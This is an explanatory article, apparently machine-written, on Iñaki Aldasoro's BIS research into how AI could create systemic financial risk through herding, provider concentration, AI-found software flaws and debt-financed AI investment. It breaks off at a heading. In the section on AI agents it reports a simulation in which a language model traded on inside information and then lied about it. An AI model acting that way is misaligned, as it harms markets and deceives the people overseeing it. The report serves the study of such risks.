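# Iñaki Aldasoro on AI as a source of systemic financial risk

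## Aldasoro's work and the argument that AI makes markets herd

Iñaki Aldasoro is a principal economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel, Switzerland, that central banks own and use as a bank, a meeting place and a research centre. Since 2024 Aldasoro has written, nearly always with co-authors, about how artificial intelligence could affect the financial system. Much of that work concerns systemic risk, which is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system as a whole stops working properly. Two more terms come up throughout. Procyclicality is the tendency of financial behaviour to amplify booms and busts, as when banks lend freely in good years and cut borrowers off in bad ones. Herding is when many market participants make the same trades or decisions at the same time.

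Iñaki Aldasoro works on financial stability policy and joined the BIS in October 2016 after consulting for the European Systemic Risk Board, according to the BIS's profile page, *Iñaki Aldasoro*. Aldasoro's early research included contagion between banks. EconPapers' *Details about Iñaki Aldasoro* lists *Bank networks: contagion, systemic risk and prudential policy* (2016) and several studies of how loans between banks make some banks dangerous to the rest.

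Aldasoro's AI papers began in 2024 with one on output and inflation, written with Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Daniel Rees, and others on households' use of AI and on cyber security in central banks. The broadest is *Intelligent financial system*, written with Gambacorta, Anton Korinek, Vatsala Shreeti and Merlin Stein, which was released as a working paper in June 2024 and published in the *Journal of Financial Stability* in 2025. An experiment with Ajit Desai of the Bank of Canada followed in November 2025, and papers on the financing of the AI boom and on AI in European firms followed in 2026. The working papers carry a notice that the views in them are not necessarily those of the BIS.

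Aldasoro has very little public material on AI outside the papers. The BIS page lists one podcast on AI, a 23-minute conversation with Doerr from May 2024, and describes it as being about inflation, the global economy and consumers. Aldasoro's website points to an episode of the podcast *Odd Lots*, but that episode is about money.

### From shared data to shared reactions

*Intelligent financial system* starts by describing finance as the brain of the economy. Many people each know a little about firms, harvests and borrowers. Trading and lending condense that knowledge into prices, which people use to decide where capital should go. How well this works depends on the tools available, from the abacus and double-entry book-keeping to the office computers of the 1950s and now AI.

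A price pools many judgements, whose errors partly cancel if people make them independently but accumulate if they come from one source. Aldasoro and colleagues think that machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules someone has written out, pushes finance towards the second case. Large datasets are cheaper to collect at scale, so a few producers, such as big technology companies, supply the data on which many firms train their models, and those models then tend to react alike. Firms can also use similar optimisation methods without intending to copy each other, which the paper calls "model herding". Their systems then respond to a market signal at the same moment, and buyers disappear just when sellers need them. Reliance on the same outside suppliers makes this worse. The remaining factor is network links between firms, which the paper covers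 with one sentence and some references. This is a little surprising given how much of Aldasoro's earlier research was on those links.

Supervisors may notice herding late because complex models are hard to interpret. A regulator who sees ten firms selling may not be able to tell whether they are selling for the same reason.

Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, inherits these problems. The paper's example is automated investment advice. If competing advisers build on the same few general-purpose models, customers of rival banks will get much the same recommendations. Aldasoro and colleagues say that automaticity, speed and ubiquity strengthen this effect. Automaticity removes the person who might have hesitated before selling, speed shortens the time in which anyone could intervene, and ubiquity enlarges the part of the market that moves together. They also worry about the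 new kinds of data that language models make usable, which often cover only a short period. A model trained on a few calm years has learned little that applies in a crisis.

### The precedents of 1987 and 2007

In October 1987, US share prices had their biggest one-day percentage fall. Like earlier investigators, Aldasoro and colleagues put much of the blame on portfolio insurance, a strategy in which computers automatically placed sell orders once prices dropped below a set level. The rule made sense for a single institution because it capped the loss, but it caused trouble when so many institutions followed it.

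A made-up example shows how such rules trigger one another. Ten funds hold the same share, which trades at 100. Each fund sells one block of shares for every point that the price falls below 100, and each block sold lowers the price by another 0.08 points. Bad news then lowers the price by 5 points. The ten funds sell 50 blocks, which lowers the price by another 4 points. That triggers the sale of 40 more blocks, which lowers it by 3.2 points, and so on. The total fall is 5 / (1 − 10 × 0.08) = 25 points, five times the effect of the news alone. If only two funds follow the rule and the others don't trade, the price falls by about 6 points. With thirteen funds, each round of selling is larger than the last, and the price stops falling only when someone who isn't following the rule buys.

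The paper mentions the 2007 case only in a footnote, though it is the closer parallel. In August 2007, several hedge funds (private investment funds for institutions and the wealthy) that used statistical models to pick shares suffered sudden losses at the same time. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, whom Aldasoro and colleagues cite, saw model herding as one of the main reasons. The funds had built their models separately and kept them secret but ended up with similar holdings, so when some funds sold, the value of the others' holdings fell.

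Both episodes make it credible that similar strategies can reinforce one another. But neither involved anything like today's AI or can show whether AI makes strategies *more* alike than they would be anyway. Human fund managers also read the same news and copy one another.

### What AI agents might add

The paper's more speculative claims concern AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human intervention. A highly capable agent given one narrow goal, such as profit, may pursue it in ways that harm anything its instructions leave out, including the stability of the market it trades in. Adding rules might not prevent this, because Aldasoro and colleagues expect that agents could become better than any human at obeying the letter of a regulation while defeating its purpose. Their evidence is one simulation from 2023, in which Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had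 a language model trade shares for profit. The model traded on inside information despite recognising that this was illegal, and then lied about it.

In June 2024 this was mostly a forecast. The only agents the authors could point to were prototypes for writing software, and their remark that agents might be limited in their planning applied to the agents of that time, not to current ones.

An appendix asks whether the financial crisis of 2008 would have been worse if AI agents had already been at work in the economy. It takes six causes of the crisis from the literature and considers how agents might have affected each. Its entries come down to this:

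| Cause of the 2008 crisis | How agents might have made it worse | How agents might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Poor assessment of risk | Automatic assessments that are correlated, biased or manipulated | Assessments that draw on more information |
| Poor sharing of risk | More complex securitisation (the bundling of loans into tradable securities) | No benefit suggested |
| Complexity that hampered supervisors | Further complexity | Supervisors could use AI too |
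| Weak oversight of rating agencies | No harm suggested | Oversight that is easier to scale up |
| Links between institutions | Agents that depend on each other in opaque ways across the world | Uncorrelated agents that spot dangerous links beforehand |
| Misaligned incentives | Agents that serve the public interest worse than bankers did | Agents that serve it better |

Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that widespread use of agents could raise the risk of a crisis, although five of their six entries include a possible benefit. Their concern is that the harm depends largely on how correlated the agents are. They saw little progress in reducing that correlation, because a concentrated industry was building its models on similar data and with similar training. They call the exercise simple, attach no probabilities to it and leave out causes such as home-ownership programmes as too specific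 to their time.

### An agent in the payments department

Aldasoro and Desai (2025) then tested, in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, whether a general-purpose language model could act as an agent managing a bank's liquidity, the money it has on hand to make payments during the day. They set the test in a real-time gross settlement system, where banks send each other large payments that settle individually and immediately. To pay, a bank needs either money from the central bank, for which it must pledge collateral, or money that other banks have just sent it. Holding too much liquidity is expensive, but holding too little delays payments.

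The authors told OpenAI's o3 model to act as a cash manager and described each situation in a few sentences. In the simplest one, the model had $10, two $1 payments waiting, and a possible urgent $10 payment in the next period. It held back both small payments in all ten runs. It did the same in every run when the authors lowered the chance of the urgent payment to 0.5%, and in seven of ten runs at 0.1%.

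The model's answers varied slightly more in harder cases. In one, it had payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2 and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment. It sent only the $1 in nine of ten runs, which Aldasoro and Desai do not consider fully optimal. When it had to decide how much liquidity to buy at the start of a day on which incoming payments were very likely, it chose $5 in eight runs and more in the other two. In another test, a ChatGPT agent worked through an online form of such decisions by itself. It tended to ask for a human when something looked wrong, such as when a client who usually sent between $1 million and $5 million ordered several transfers of $50 million.

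Aldasoro and Desai see prudence in these answers, and a sign that banks could automate routine cash management. The answers are less comforting when it comes to herding, because one bank's outgoing payment is another bank's incoming money. If every bank withheld small payments because of a one-in-two-hundred chance of an urgent one, each would be waiting for funds that the others were holding, and Aldasoro and Desai describe how delays can grow into gridlock. Giving the same answer ten times out of ten makes an agent reliable at one bank, but it would also make twenty banks using that agent act alike. The experiment had only one agent at a time, though, and they leave the interaction of several to later work, so the extent of this effect in practice is unknown.

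### Do AI agents herd in experiments?

*Intelligent financial system* bases its argument on mechanisms and analogies, and cites earlier surveys for the effects of similar algorithms. It does not measure herding itself. Other researchers have since put AI agents into artificial markets, with mixed results.

The result hardest to reconcile with the argument comes from Hansen and Lee (2025), Federal Reserve System economists writing in their own name. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, they repeated an experiment that had originally used 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Traders act in turn, and each gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier traders did. A trader who buys on a favorable hint and sells on an unfavorable one is using private information, while one who would do the same thing regardless of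 the hint is in an information cascade. Herding is a cascade in which the trader follows the crowd.

Four language models played the game in place of the professionals: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. They followed their hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the game, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades made up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and around 20% of the humans'. When the models ignored their hints, they traded against the crowd.

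The models acted independently partly because they failed to learn from earlier trades. In nearly two thirds of their written explanations, they ignored those trades and worked out the asset's value from the hint alone. In one version of the game, prices adjust so slowly that following the crowd is often profitable. When Hansen and Lee told the models when to expect this, herding rose from zero to 47% of decisions, and average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A firm that uses AI for trading will tune it for profit, so its models may herd more than the untuned ones did.

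Another result from the study is closer to Aldasoro's concern. The hints in the game were colours, and when red stood for good news and green for bad, against the usual convention, the models made plain errors in a quarter of their decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet coped with the reversal, and all four models are now old, but the case shows how traders that rely on the same model all take on its quirks.

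Hansen and Lee also define herding differently from Aldasoro. They study imitation and explicitly set aside the question of what happens when everyone uses similar models. Their traders receive separate hints by design. In Aldasoro's account, firms draw on the same data, so traders who followed only their own information would still all sell on the same day.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues come closer to testing whether investors act alike without copying each other in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper. Fifty investors own a fund, and thirty of them can cash in early for a payment of 1. To make each payment, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss. Suppose the fund's investments will return 1.2 per share. If nobody else leaves, staying is the better choice. If the other 29 who can leave all do, the one who stays ends up with about 0.79.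 The better choice therefore depends on what the others do, unless the fund's prospects are very poor or very good.

The researchers first filled the thirty places with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. Across 500,000 rounds, each program kept a running estimate of what staying and leaving had paid. The programs coordinated almost perfectly, all leaving when the fund's prospects were below a certain level and all staying when they were above it. The researchers then made the fund pay out either in full or not at all, while keeping the average return the same. This change makes no difference to an investor who cares only about averages, but the programs now cashed in far too often, even at levels where staying was better whatever the others did. Every zero payout cuts a program's estimate for staying by a tenth. Once that estimate drops below the certain payment for leaving,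 the program hardly ever stays again, so it rarely collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. This is called the hot stove effect, after a cat that gets burned once and then avoids cold stoves as well.

Language models behaved differently. Anand and colleagues sent the same prompt to DeepSeek's R1 model thirty times, with its randomness set to zero. The gamble barely affected the answers. In the middle range, though, the thirty copies gave different answers because their written reasoning relied on different guesses about what the others would do. They reasoned in the same way only when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's prospects.

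So identical models given identical instructions sometimes acted differently, which is evidence against the simplest version of model herding. The Q-learning programs are evidence for it, because they exited together when they had no need to, without copying one another. Which result matters more depends on what firms use. In a shorter account of the work, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) put algorithmic trading based on machine learning at 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. But real trading systems are much more elaborate than textbook Q-learning.

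Disagreement among language models can also do damage when decisions repeat. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) gave fifteen artificial depositors twelve rounds in which to leave their money in a bank or withdraw it. The bank survives if they stay, but withdrawals can force it to sell assets at a discount, which weakens it for the remaining depositors. Across seven leading models, the bank failed in 77% of runs, and with four of the models it failed every time. In a similar game, in which eight creditors decide whether to renew their loans, the borrower defaulted in 83% of runs. A crowdfunding game, where hesitation does no immediate harm, failed in only 23%. As in the example of the ten funds, the collapse comes where each exit gives the others a better reason to leave.

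Fu and colleagues also found that bank failures fell to 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members committed to staying for a time. The researchers chose the numbers in the game so that banks could either survive or fail, so the 77% is not an estimate for real banks. It also compares models only with one another, not with people. Price bubbles look even harder to predict. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which had language models trade in simulated asset markets, concluded that so many kinds of market behaviour can emerge that it is hard to know whether a bubble will form.

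Hansen and Lee, Anand and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues ran their main experiments in markets that each contained copies of a single model or algorithm. Aldasoro's claim is about what happens when a market moves from many different people and programs to a few similar ones. Testing that claim would require running the same market both ways and comparing the results.

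## Dependence on a few providers, cyber attacks and fraud

Banks can fail together if their AI systems come from the same supplier, even if those systems never make the same trade. In *Financial intelligence*, a short policy brief based on *Intelligent financial system*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) argue that a few big technology companies hold the models, the data and the computing power. This concentration can weaken competition and make each company a single point of failure, meaning that its breakdown would stop many firms at once. The risk here is that the systems stop working or an attacker gets into them, unlike in model herding, where they all sell while working as intended.

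Banks that consider only their own outages might accept this risk because a shared supplier can be more reliable than their own systems. In a hypothetical example, ten banks each run their own computers, and each bank's system is down on 1% of days, independently of the others. All ten almost never fail on the same day. If they all move to one supplier with outages on 0.5% of days, each bank has half as many outages, but all ten stop together almost two days a year.

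### What the cloud data can show

Aldasoro made this argument about cloud services, which rent out computing power and storage over the internet, before making it about AI. It appears in *The drivers of cyber risk*, a working paper by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020) that used 3,228 cyber incidents. The published version (2022) used 3,705 incidents at 2,445 organisations in the United States. The incidents came from a commercial database and included accidents as well as attacks. Half of them cost less than $117,000, but the average was $10.4 million because a few cost far more.

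The 2022 version estimates an equation of roughly this form:

log(cost) = a × log(revenue) + b × (number of linked incidents) + c × (deliberate or not) + d × (cloud use) + other factors

The researchers did not know which firms used cloud services, so they used a survey to measure the share of firms in each industry that spent at least half of their IT budget on the cloud. This share ranged from about 6% to 26%. Their estimate of d was about −0.04, meaning that costs were about 4% lower for each additional percentage point of cloud use. The result was fragile, because with cloud use as the only industry measure in the equation, the estimate was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. It reached 4% once the researchers also accounted for how much of an industry's information was digital.

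Averages are a poor guide to tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses, so the authors estimated the same relationship separately for cheap and expensive incidents. Deliberate attacks cost 66% less than accidents on average, but among the most expensive incidents they tended to cost more than accidents. The authors expected a similar reversal for cloud use if it raised tail risk. Instead, the saving associated with cloud use shrank towards zero among the costliest incidents but never became an extra cost.

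Aldasoro and his co-authors infer that growing cloud dependence is "likely to increase tail risks" from the concentration of the cloud market and a 2019 article by Danielsson and Macrae. The reasoning is that a cloud provider absorbs small shocks because its security is better than most customers could manage alone, but once an attack gets past that security, the connections that made the system efficient can spread the damage. Using several providers may help less than it seems to, since they may share an operating system with the same flaw.

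The data could hardly have settled the matter, because they cover the direct costs to the firm that had the incident and leave out losses to the rest of the economy, which are what make a failure systemic. The closest available test is whether cloud use raises or lowers the cost of incidents that affect several firms, and the two versions seem to disagree on this. The 2020 version reports that cloud use reduced the extra cost of such incidents. A footnote in the 2022 version says, without figures, that they tended to cost more when the firms had a larger cloud share. Neither version can show that the cloud caused the lower costs. Finance, for example, uses the cloud heavily but also spends a lot on IT and faces strict regulation.

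The inference may still hold, because a provider can become a single point of failure long before it fails. But the evidence of greater tail risk is weaker than the evidence of lower average costs, and it concerns cloud services rather than AI models.

### What central banks' security experts expected

Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues surveyed cyber security experts at 32 central banks in January 2024 for *Generative artificial intelligence and cyber security in central banking* (2024). They report that 71% were already using generative AI and another 26% planned to within one or two years. The first figure may be too high, because they asked only about "AI systems", and central banks had used older kinds of machine learning for some time. Only 19% had a finished strategy for adopting AI.

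Three quarters of the experts agreed at least partly that AI would bring their organisation more benefits than risks, and 6% disagreed. The benefit they named most often was detecting cyber threats, but 96% rated the risk of using AI in cyber security at 5 or more out of 10.

They worried most about social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving away information or access, and about unauthorised disclosure of data. Social engineering can lead to such disclosure, since a deceived employee may hand over confidential files.

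The experts were asked about the shortage of staff with AI skills, and dependence on outside vendors was their second-highest concern, after the lack of expertise itself. A central bank that can't hire enough specialists has to take what suppliers offer, and one respondent complained of "being driven by suppliers with their best interest at heart". This concern is narrower than the risk of a single point of failure, and the experts were not asked how likely it was that many institutions would lose the same supplier at once.

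### Deepfakes, phishing and fraud detection

Generative AI makes social engineering easier and more convincing. Aldasoro and colleagues point to deepfakes, which imitate a real person's voice or appearance, and to phishing, in which criminals send messages that seem to come from someone trustworthy. Phishing messages used to be standard texts sent to thousands of people, but a language model can adapt one to a single employee, even if the sender writes that employee's language poorly. Attackers can then steal data or lock a bank out of its systems until it pays a ransom.

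Such fraud was expensive even before generative AI. In the 2022 study by Aldasoro and colleagues, phishing and bank card copying made up only 5% of incidents but were among the costliest types, after adjusting for firm size and other factors. Most fraud hurts one firm or customer at a time. To become systemic, it would have to disrupt something many firms share, such as a payment system, or make people doubt that their money is safe. Aldasoro and colleagues mention that attacks on central banks could undermine trust and, in the extreme, financial stability, but don't explain how.

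Banks also use AI against fraud. Software can compare each payment with a customer's usual behaviour and stop it if it looks wrong, as the agent in Aldasoro and Desai's experiment did when it queried several unusually large transfers. Aldasoro and colleagues list fraud detection and anti-money-laundering work among the established uses of AI in payments. The concentration argument applies to these defences too, because if many banks buy the same detection system, a fraud that gets past it at one bank will probably get past it at the others.

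### The Mythos bulletin

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find software flaws and work out how to exploit them, and released it only to selected partners. In July, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) asked in *A Mythos moment?* whether such models call for a fundamental rethink of the resilience of financial infrastructure.

Their evidence on capabilities comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In one set of tests, a model has to find a planted flaw and use it to retrieve hidden text. Mythos solved 68.6% of the expert-level tasks, more than any earlier model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out a few weeks later and solved 71.4%. Both models also completed the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network in some of their ten attempts. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos therefore gave defenders a lead of only weeks over anyone who could use a rival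 model for attacks. The scores are already dated, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small units of text or code that a model reads and writes. That would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos, about a fifth as much with other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest ones, such as DeepSeek. These prices are per attempt, so if one attempt in three succeeds, each success costs three times as much. The bulletin includes no test results showing that the cheapest models could complete such an attack.

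The authors think costs may favour attackers because a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a bank has 1,000 systems and pays $5,000 to check each one, for a total of $5 million. If 20 of the systems have a usable flaw, an attacker who pays the same price per system and tries them in random order would need about 50 attempts on average to find one, and would spend roughly $250,000. The bank also has to repeat its checks as its software changes. The example leaves out some of the bank's advantages, such as knowing its own systems, and the fact that one repair to a shared program can protect everyone who installs it.

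Aldasoro and colleagues think AI is good at cyber attacks because the work follows a set sequence and it is quickly clear whether each step has succeeded, but they point out that defenders can use the same properties. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. The authors leave open whether fixes will stay at that level or fall as bugs run out, which depends on how many more the next models can find.

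They also counted the software flaws in a public US government database that were rated critical, with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. The number rose from about seven a day in 2018–21 to ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026, though the last figure covers only seven weeks. They warn that the counts also grow with the software industry and the number of security researchers. A higher count doesn't mean that attackers are ahead, since a flaw enters the database only after someone has disclosed it.

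The stock market evidence is harder to interpret. Shares in several cyber security companies fell sharply around the announcement, relative to what their usual relationship to the Nasdaq 100 index would predict. This is odd if investors expected more danger, which should increase sales of security products. Many observers thought investors feared that the new models would make existing products obsolete. Aldasoro and colleagues add a more benign explanation, that firms may need fewer outside products because AI strengthens their own defences. Under either explanation, the fall is better evidence about the prospects of security companies than about the safety of banks.

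### What happened after the bulletin

The number of recorded flaws kept rising. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November 2026, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. These totals include flaws of every severity, so they are not directly comparable with the bulletin's. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI. The count has also risen because more organisations can now register flaws, according to the tracking site Zero Day Clock.

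VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of discovered flaws, a share that has held steady. The share was similar for flaws found with AI in the first half of 2026, when attackers exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

A steady share of a doubled total still means twice as many exploited flaws, but other counts show smaller increases. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cisco's security researchers found a 105% rise in recorded flaws in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 141 newly disclosed and exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. At that pace the yearly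 total would rise by about two thirds. Attacks are increasing on all these measures, but there is little sign that they are increasing faster than discoveries of flaws.

Repairs are the bigger problem. Google's researchers found that attackers are getting better at using AI to exploit flaws that already have a fix, so banks that install fixes slowly are more exposed than before. Aldasoro and colleagues had noted that the complicated software behind payments and trading makes this work hard. Many other flaws have no fix yet. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic and its partners use Mythos to search important software for flaws. In early November, Anthropic's records listed 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes. Nearly 12,000 of the findings and 15 of the fixes had been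 added since September.

That comparison makes the backlog look worse than it is. The 37,966 figure counts candidates that the model produced. Outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The records also leave out repairs that partners such as Microsoft make to their own products, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). A fairer comparison is with the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. The projects had fixed 629 of these, or 12%, by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

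Most of the reported flaws still have no confirmed fix, and banks depend on open-source software too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's normal wait before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. This may push developers to work faster, but if they can't keep up, more flaws will become public before a fix exists.

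The later evidence supports the bulletin's concern about costs, but mainly the cost of fixing flaws. AI has made flaws much cheaper for both attackers and defenders to find, but people still have to check the reports, write the fixes and install them. The figures cover all kinds of software, so we can't tell from them how much the risk to banks has changed.

### How the emphasis moved between 2024 and 2026

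In 2024 Aldasoro and co-authors wrote mostly about the risks that AI could help deceive people and that AI suppliers could fail. By 2026 they were more concerned with AI that finds flaws in the software that financial firms share. The bulletin's data on breaches fit this change. They show a jump in the number of breaches in 2025 and a falling share that involved human action, such as an employee's mistake, although the authors caution that such data are incomplete. The 2024 survey paper presented AI as a net benefit for cyber security, while the bulletin warns that attackers may gain more from it than defenders.

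The bulletin favours giving defenders the most capable models before attackers get them, but only a few companies make those models. A bank that relies on one of them to find and fix its security flaws becomes more dependent on the kind of supplier that worried Aldasoro in 2024. If that supplier failed during a wave of attacks, many banks would lose the same defence at the same time. The bulletin calls for closer oversight of suppliers but does not discuss this trade-off between better defence and greater dependence.

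## The AI investment boom and disruption of the wider economy

A bank that never used AI could still lose money because of it if AI left the bank's customers unable to repay their loans. Aldasoro and colleagues considered this possibility in *Intelligent financial system* in 2024. By 2026 Aldasoro was writing more about the debt that technology companies take on to build AI. These dangers are almost opposites, since the first arises if AI works so well that it ruins borrowers, and the second if it earns too little to pay for itself.

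### The two scenarios of 2024

The optimistic scenario is a moderate rise in productivity, larger in some industries than in others. In an earlier economic model by Aldasoro and other co-authors, such a rise increases output, consumption and investment. Inflation may fall at first if households and firms don't foresee the gains, because supply then grows before demand. Later it rises, and central banks can respond by raising interest rates. Faster growth also makes existing debts easier to service. Some workers would lose their jobs and miss loan payments, which would hurt banks that lend mainly to the affected industries, but Aldasoro and colleagues don't consider these problems insurmountable.

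In the disruptive scenario, AI agents can do virtually all human work, including any new kinds that appear. Output grows explosively while the value of labour collapses. Households that lose their pay default on their mortgages and other loans. Established companies also default as they lose their revenue to new firms built around AI, perhaps faster than lenders can adjust.

Interest rates could also rise about tenfold. In standard growth theory, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

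r = ρ + θ × g

where g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is people's impatience, and θ reflects how much less an extra dollar matters to them once they are richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the interest rate is 3%. If consumption grows by 30% a year, it is 31%. People who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them much more. A company that borrowed at 3% and has to renew the loan at 31% will probably default, unless its own income has grown just as fast.

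Governments get most of their revenue from taxes on labour, so investors might start to doubt governments' ability to repay their debt too. Countries that fall behind in AI would earn less for their exports relative to what they pay for imports. Political unrest could make these problems worse.

The world as a whole becomes much richer in this scenario, so the losses come from how fast the change happens and who gets the money. A government that taxed AI profits could protect its own finances and support indebted households. Aldasoro and colleagues agree, and say that slower change and better policy would leave less cause for concern. They don't estimate the probability of either scenario.

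They cite the mechanisation of American farming in the 1920s as a precedent. It pushed more than 10% of the country's workforce out of agriculture and led to widespread mortgage defaults, which they say played an important role in the crisis of 1929. The case shows that job losses in one industry can cause losses at banks. But crop prices had also collapsed after the First World War, so mechanisation was only part of the farmers' trouble.

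Little of the disruptive scenario has happened so far. In the July bulletin *AI and the global economy*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found limited job losses, with early signs of them in occupations such as call centre work. In the United States, employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less over two years in the industries most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. Between 2023 and 2025, unemployment rose by an average of 0.75 percentage points in countries that score high on an index of AI preparedness and stayed flat in the others. The index does not measure how much a country uses AI, and the high scorers are mostly rich countries that differ from the rest in many other ways.

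### From cash to debt

The second danger is easier to see in company accounts than the first. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) estimated that US spending on data centres and on factories that make chips and other IT equipment had reached about 1% of GDP by mid-2025. Official statistics don't separate out the equipment inside data centres, so they assumed that this equipment costs three times as much as the construction. The spending added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to US growth over three years, though part of it went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to US output.

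The companies behind most of the spending used to pay for their investments from profits and had less debt than other firms. The bulletin looks at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, whose investment has been growing faster than the cash their businesses bring in. They could sell new shares, but that dilutes existing shareholders and depends on a volatile market. Borrowing instead lets them spread the cost over the life of a data centre.

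Some of the debt is private credit, loans made by investment funds rather than by banks or through public bond markets. Funds can tailor these loans to the risks of a construction project, and they usually hold them until the borrower repays. Their outstanding loans to AI-related companies grew from near zero to over $200 billion, almost 8% of all private credit.

AI-related loans make up only about 5% of the average fund's lending. But only about a fifth of funds lend to AI-related companies, so if the average includes the funds that don't, the ones that do have around a quarter of their lending in the sector.

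Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that these loans could reach $300–600 billion by 2030, assuming they grow in line with AI investment, which is projected to rise by 50% to 300%. Growth of 50% from $200 billion does give $300 billion, but growth of 300% would give $800 billion. The $600 billion figure implies growth of 200%, or a tripling. They also cite forecasts that data centre spending will rise from 0.5% of US GDP to as much as 1.3%, which is closer to a tripling, so the 300% is probably the error. The estimate assumes that private credit keeps its current share of the financing, even though the authors expect its role to grow rapidly.

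### Average borrowers with extraordinary shares

AI-related companies borrow from these funds on much the same terms as everyone else:

| | AI-related companies | Other borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Average loan | $169 million | $90 million |
| Share of loans backed by collateral | 46% | 48% |
| Average length | 4.7 years | 4.8 years |
| Interest above the benchmark rate | 6.2 percentage points | 6.1 percentage points |

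The difference in interest remains insignificant after the researchers adjust for the type of loan and borrower. Lenders therefore seem to regard AI companies as average risks, while shareholders pay prices that make sense only if those companies earn unusually high returns. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders underestimate the risks or shareholders overestimate the profits.

Both groups could be right, though, because a lender gets nothing extra when a company does very well. Suppose two firms each owe $100 and have a 10% chance of failing, in which case the lender recovers half. If they succeed, one will be worth $200 and the other $1,000. The lender expects to lose $5 on either loan and should charge both firms the same interest rate, but shares in the second firm are worth nine times as much.

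The comparison also mixes different companies, because the loan data cover businesses that a commercial database classes under AI, big data or cloud technology, and most of these are not the large companies whose shares have driven the stock market. Still, lenders are exposed because they charge these businesses an average interest rate. If shareholders turn out to be too optimistic, more of the businesses will fail than that rate allows for.

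### Why the authors called the risks moderate

According to the bulletin's summary, risks to the economy and to financial stability "appear moderate". This assessment is based mainly on a comparison with earlier investment booms. At about 1% of US GDP, the AI boom is similar in size to the American shale oil boom of the 2010s and half the size of the dot-com boom of the 1990s. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were each more than five times as large relative to GDP.

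The same comparison gives reason to doubt that a boom's size is a good guide to how much growth will fall when it ends. Growth fell by more than one percentage point on average when earlier booms ended, and it fell most after the dot-com boom, which was one of the smaller ones. The booms are also measured differently, since the 1990s figure covers investment in IT equipment and software across the economy, while the current one covers only data centres and IT factories. On the broader measure, US investment is now 5% of GDP, above its 2000 peak.

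Aldasoro and colleagues caution that a fall in AI investment could do more damage than past booms suggest if the stock market fell with it, and that some companies may be hiding leverage, the use of borrowed money, by keeping it off their balance sheets. Central Banking's *Private credit to play bigger role in AI boom* treated the second caveat as the main message and reported that hidden leverage might dispel the idea that the risks are moderate, a stronger claim than Aldasoro and colleagues made.

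Two months later, the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (Eren, Krohn and Todorov, 2026) described how technology companies can hide debt. In its hypothetical example, a technology company wants a $10 billion data centre. It sets up a separate company with investors, and together they put in $2 billion, including $400 million from the technology company. The new company borrows the other $8 billion from private credit funds and insurers, builds the data centre and rents it to the technology company for many years. The rent repays the loan, but the $8 billion doesn't count as the technology company's debt.

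Eren and co-authors call this "shadow borrowing". Banks provide credit lines to such companies, and the technology firm may guarantee part of the debt, so both could suffer losses. According to the BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of its annual economic report, the rental contracts often contain exit clauses and the same asset may serve as collateral more than once. If the tenant leaves, the lender is left with a specialised building that few others need. By October, Eren's *Building AI on credit* (2026) reported that a growing share of AI spending relied on long-term debt and complex arrangements of this kind.

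### A darker view by July

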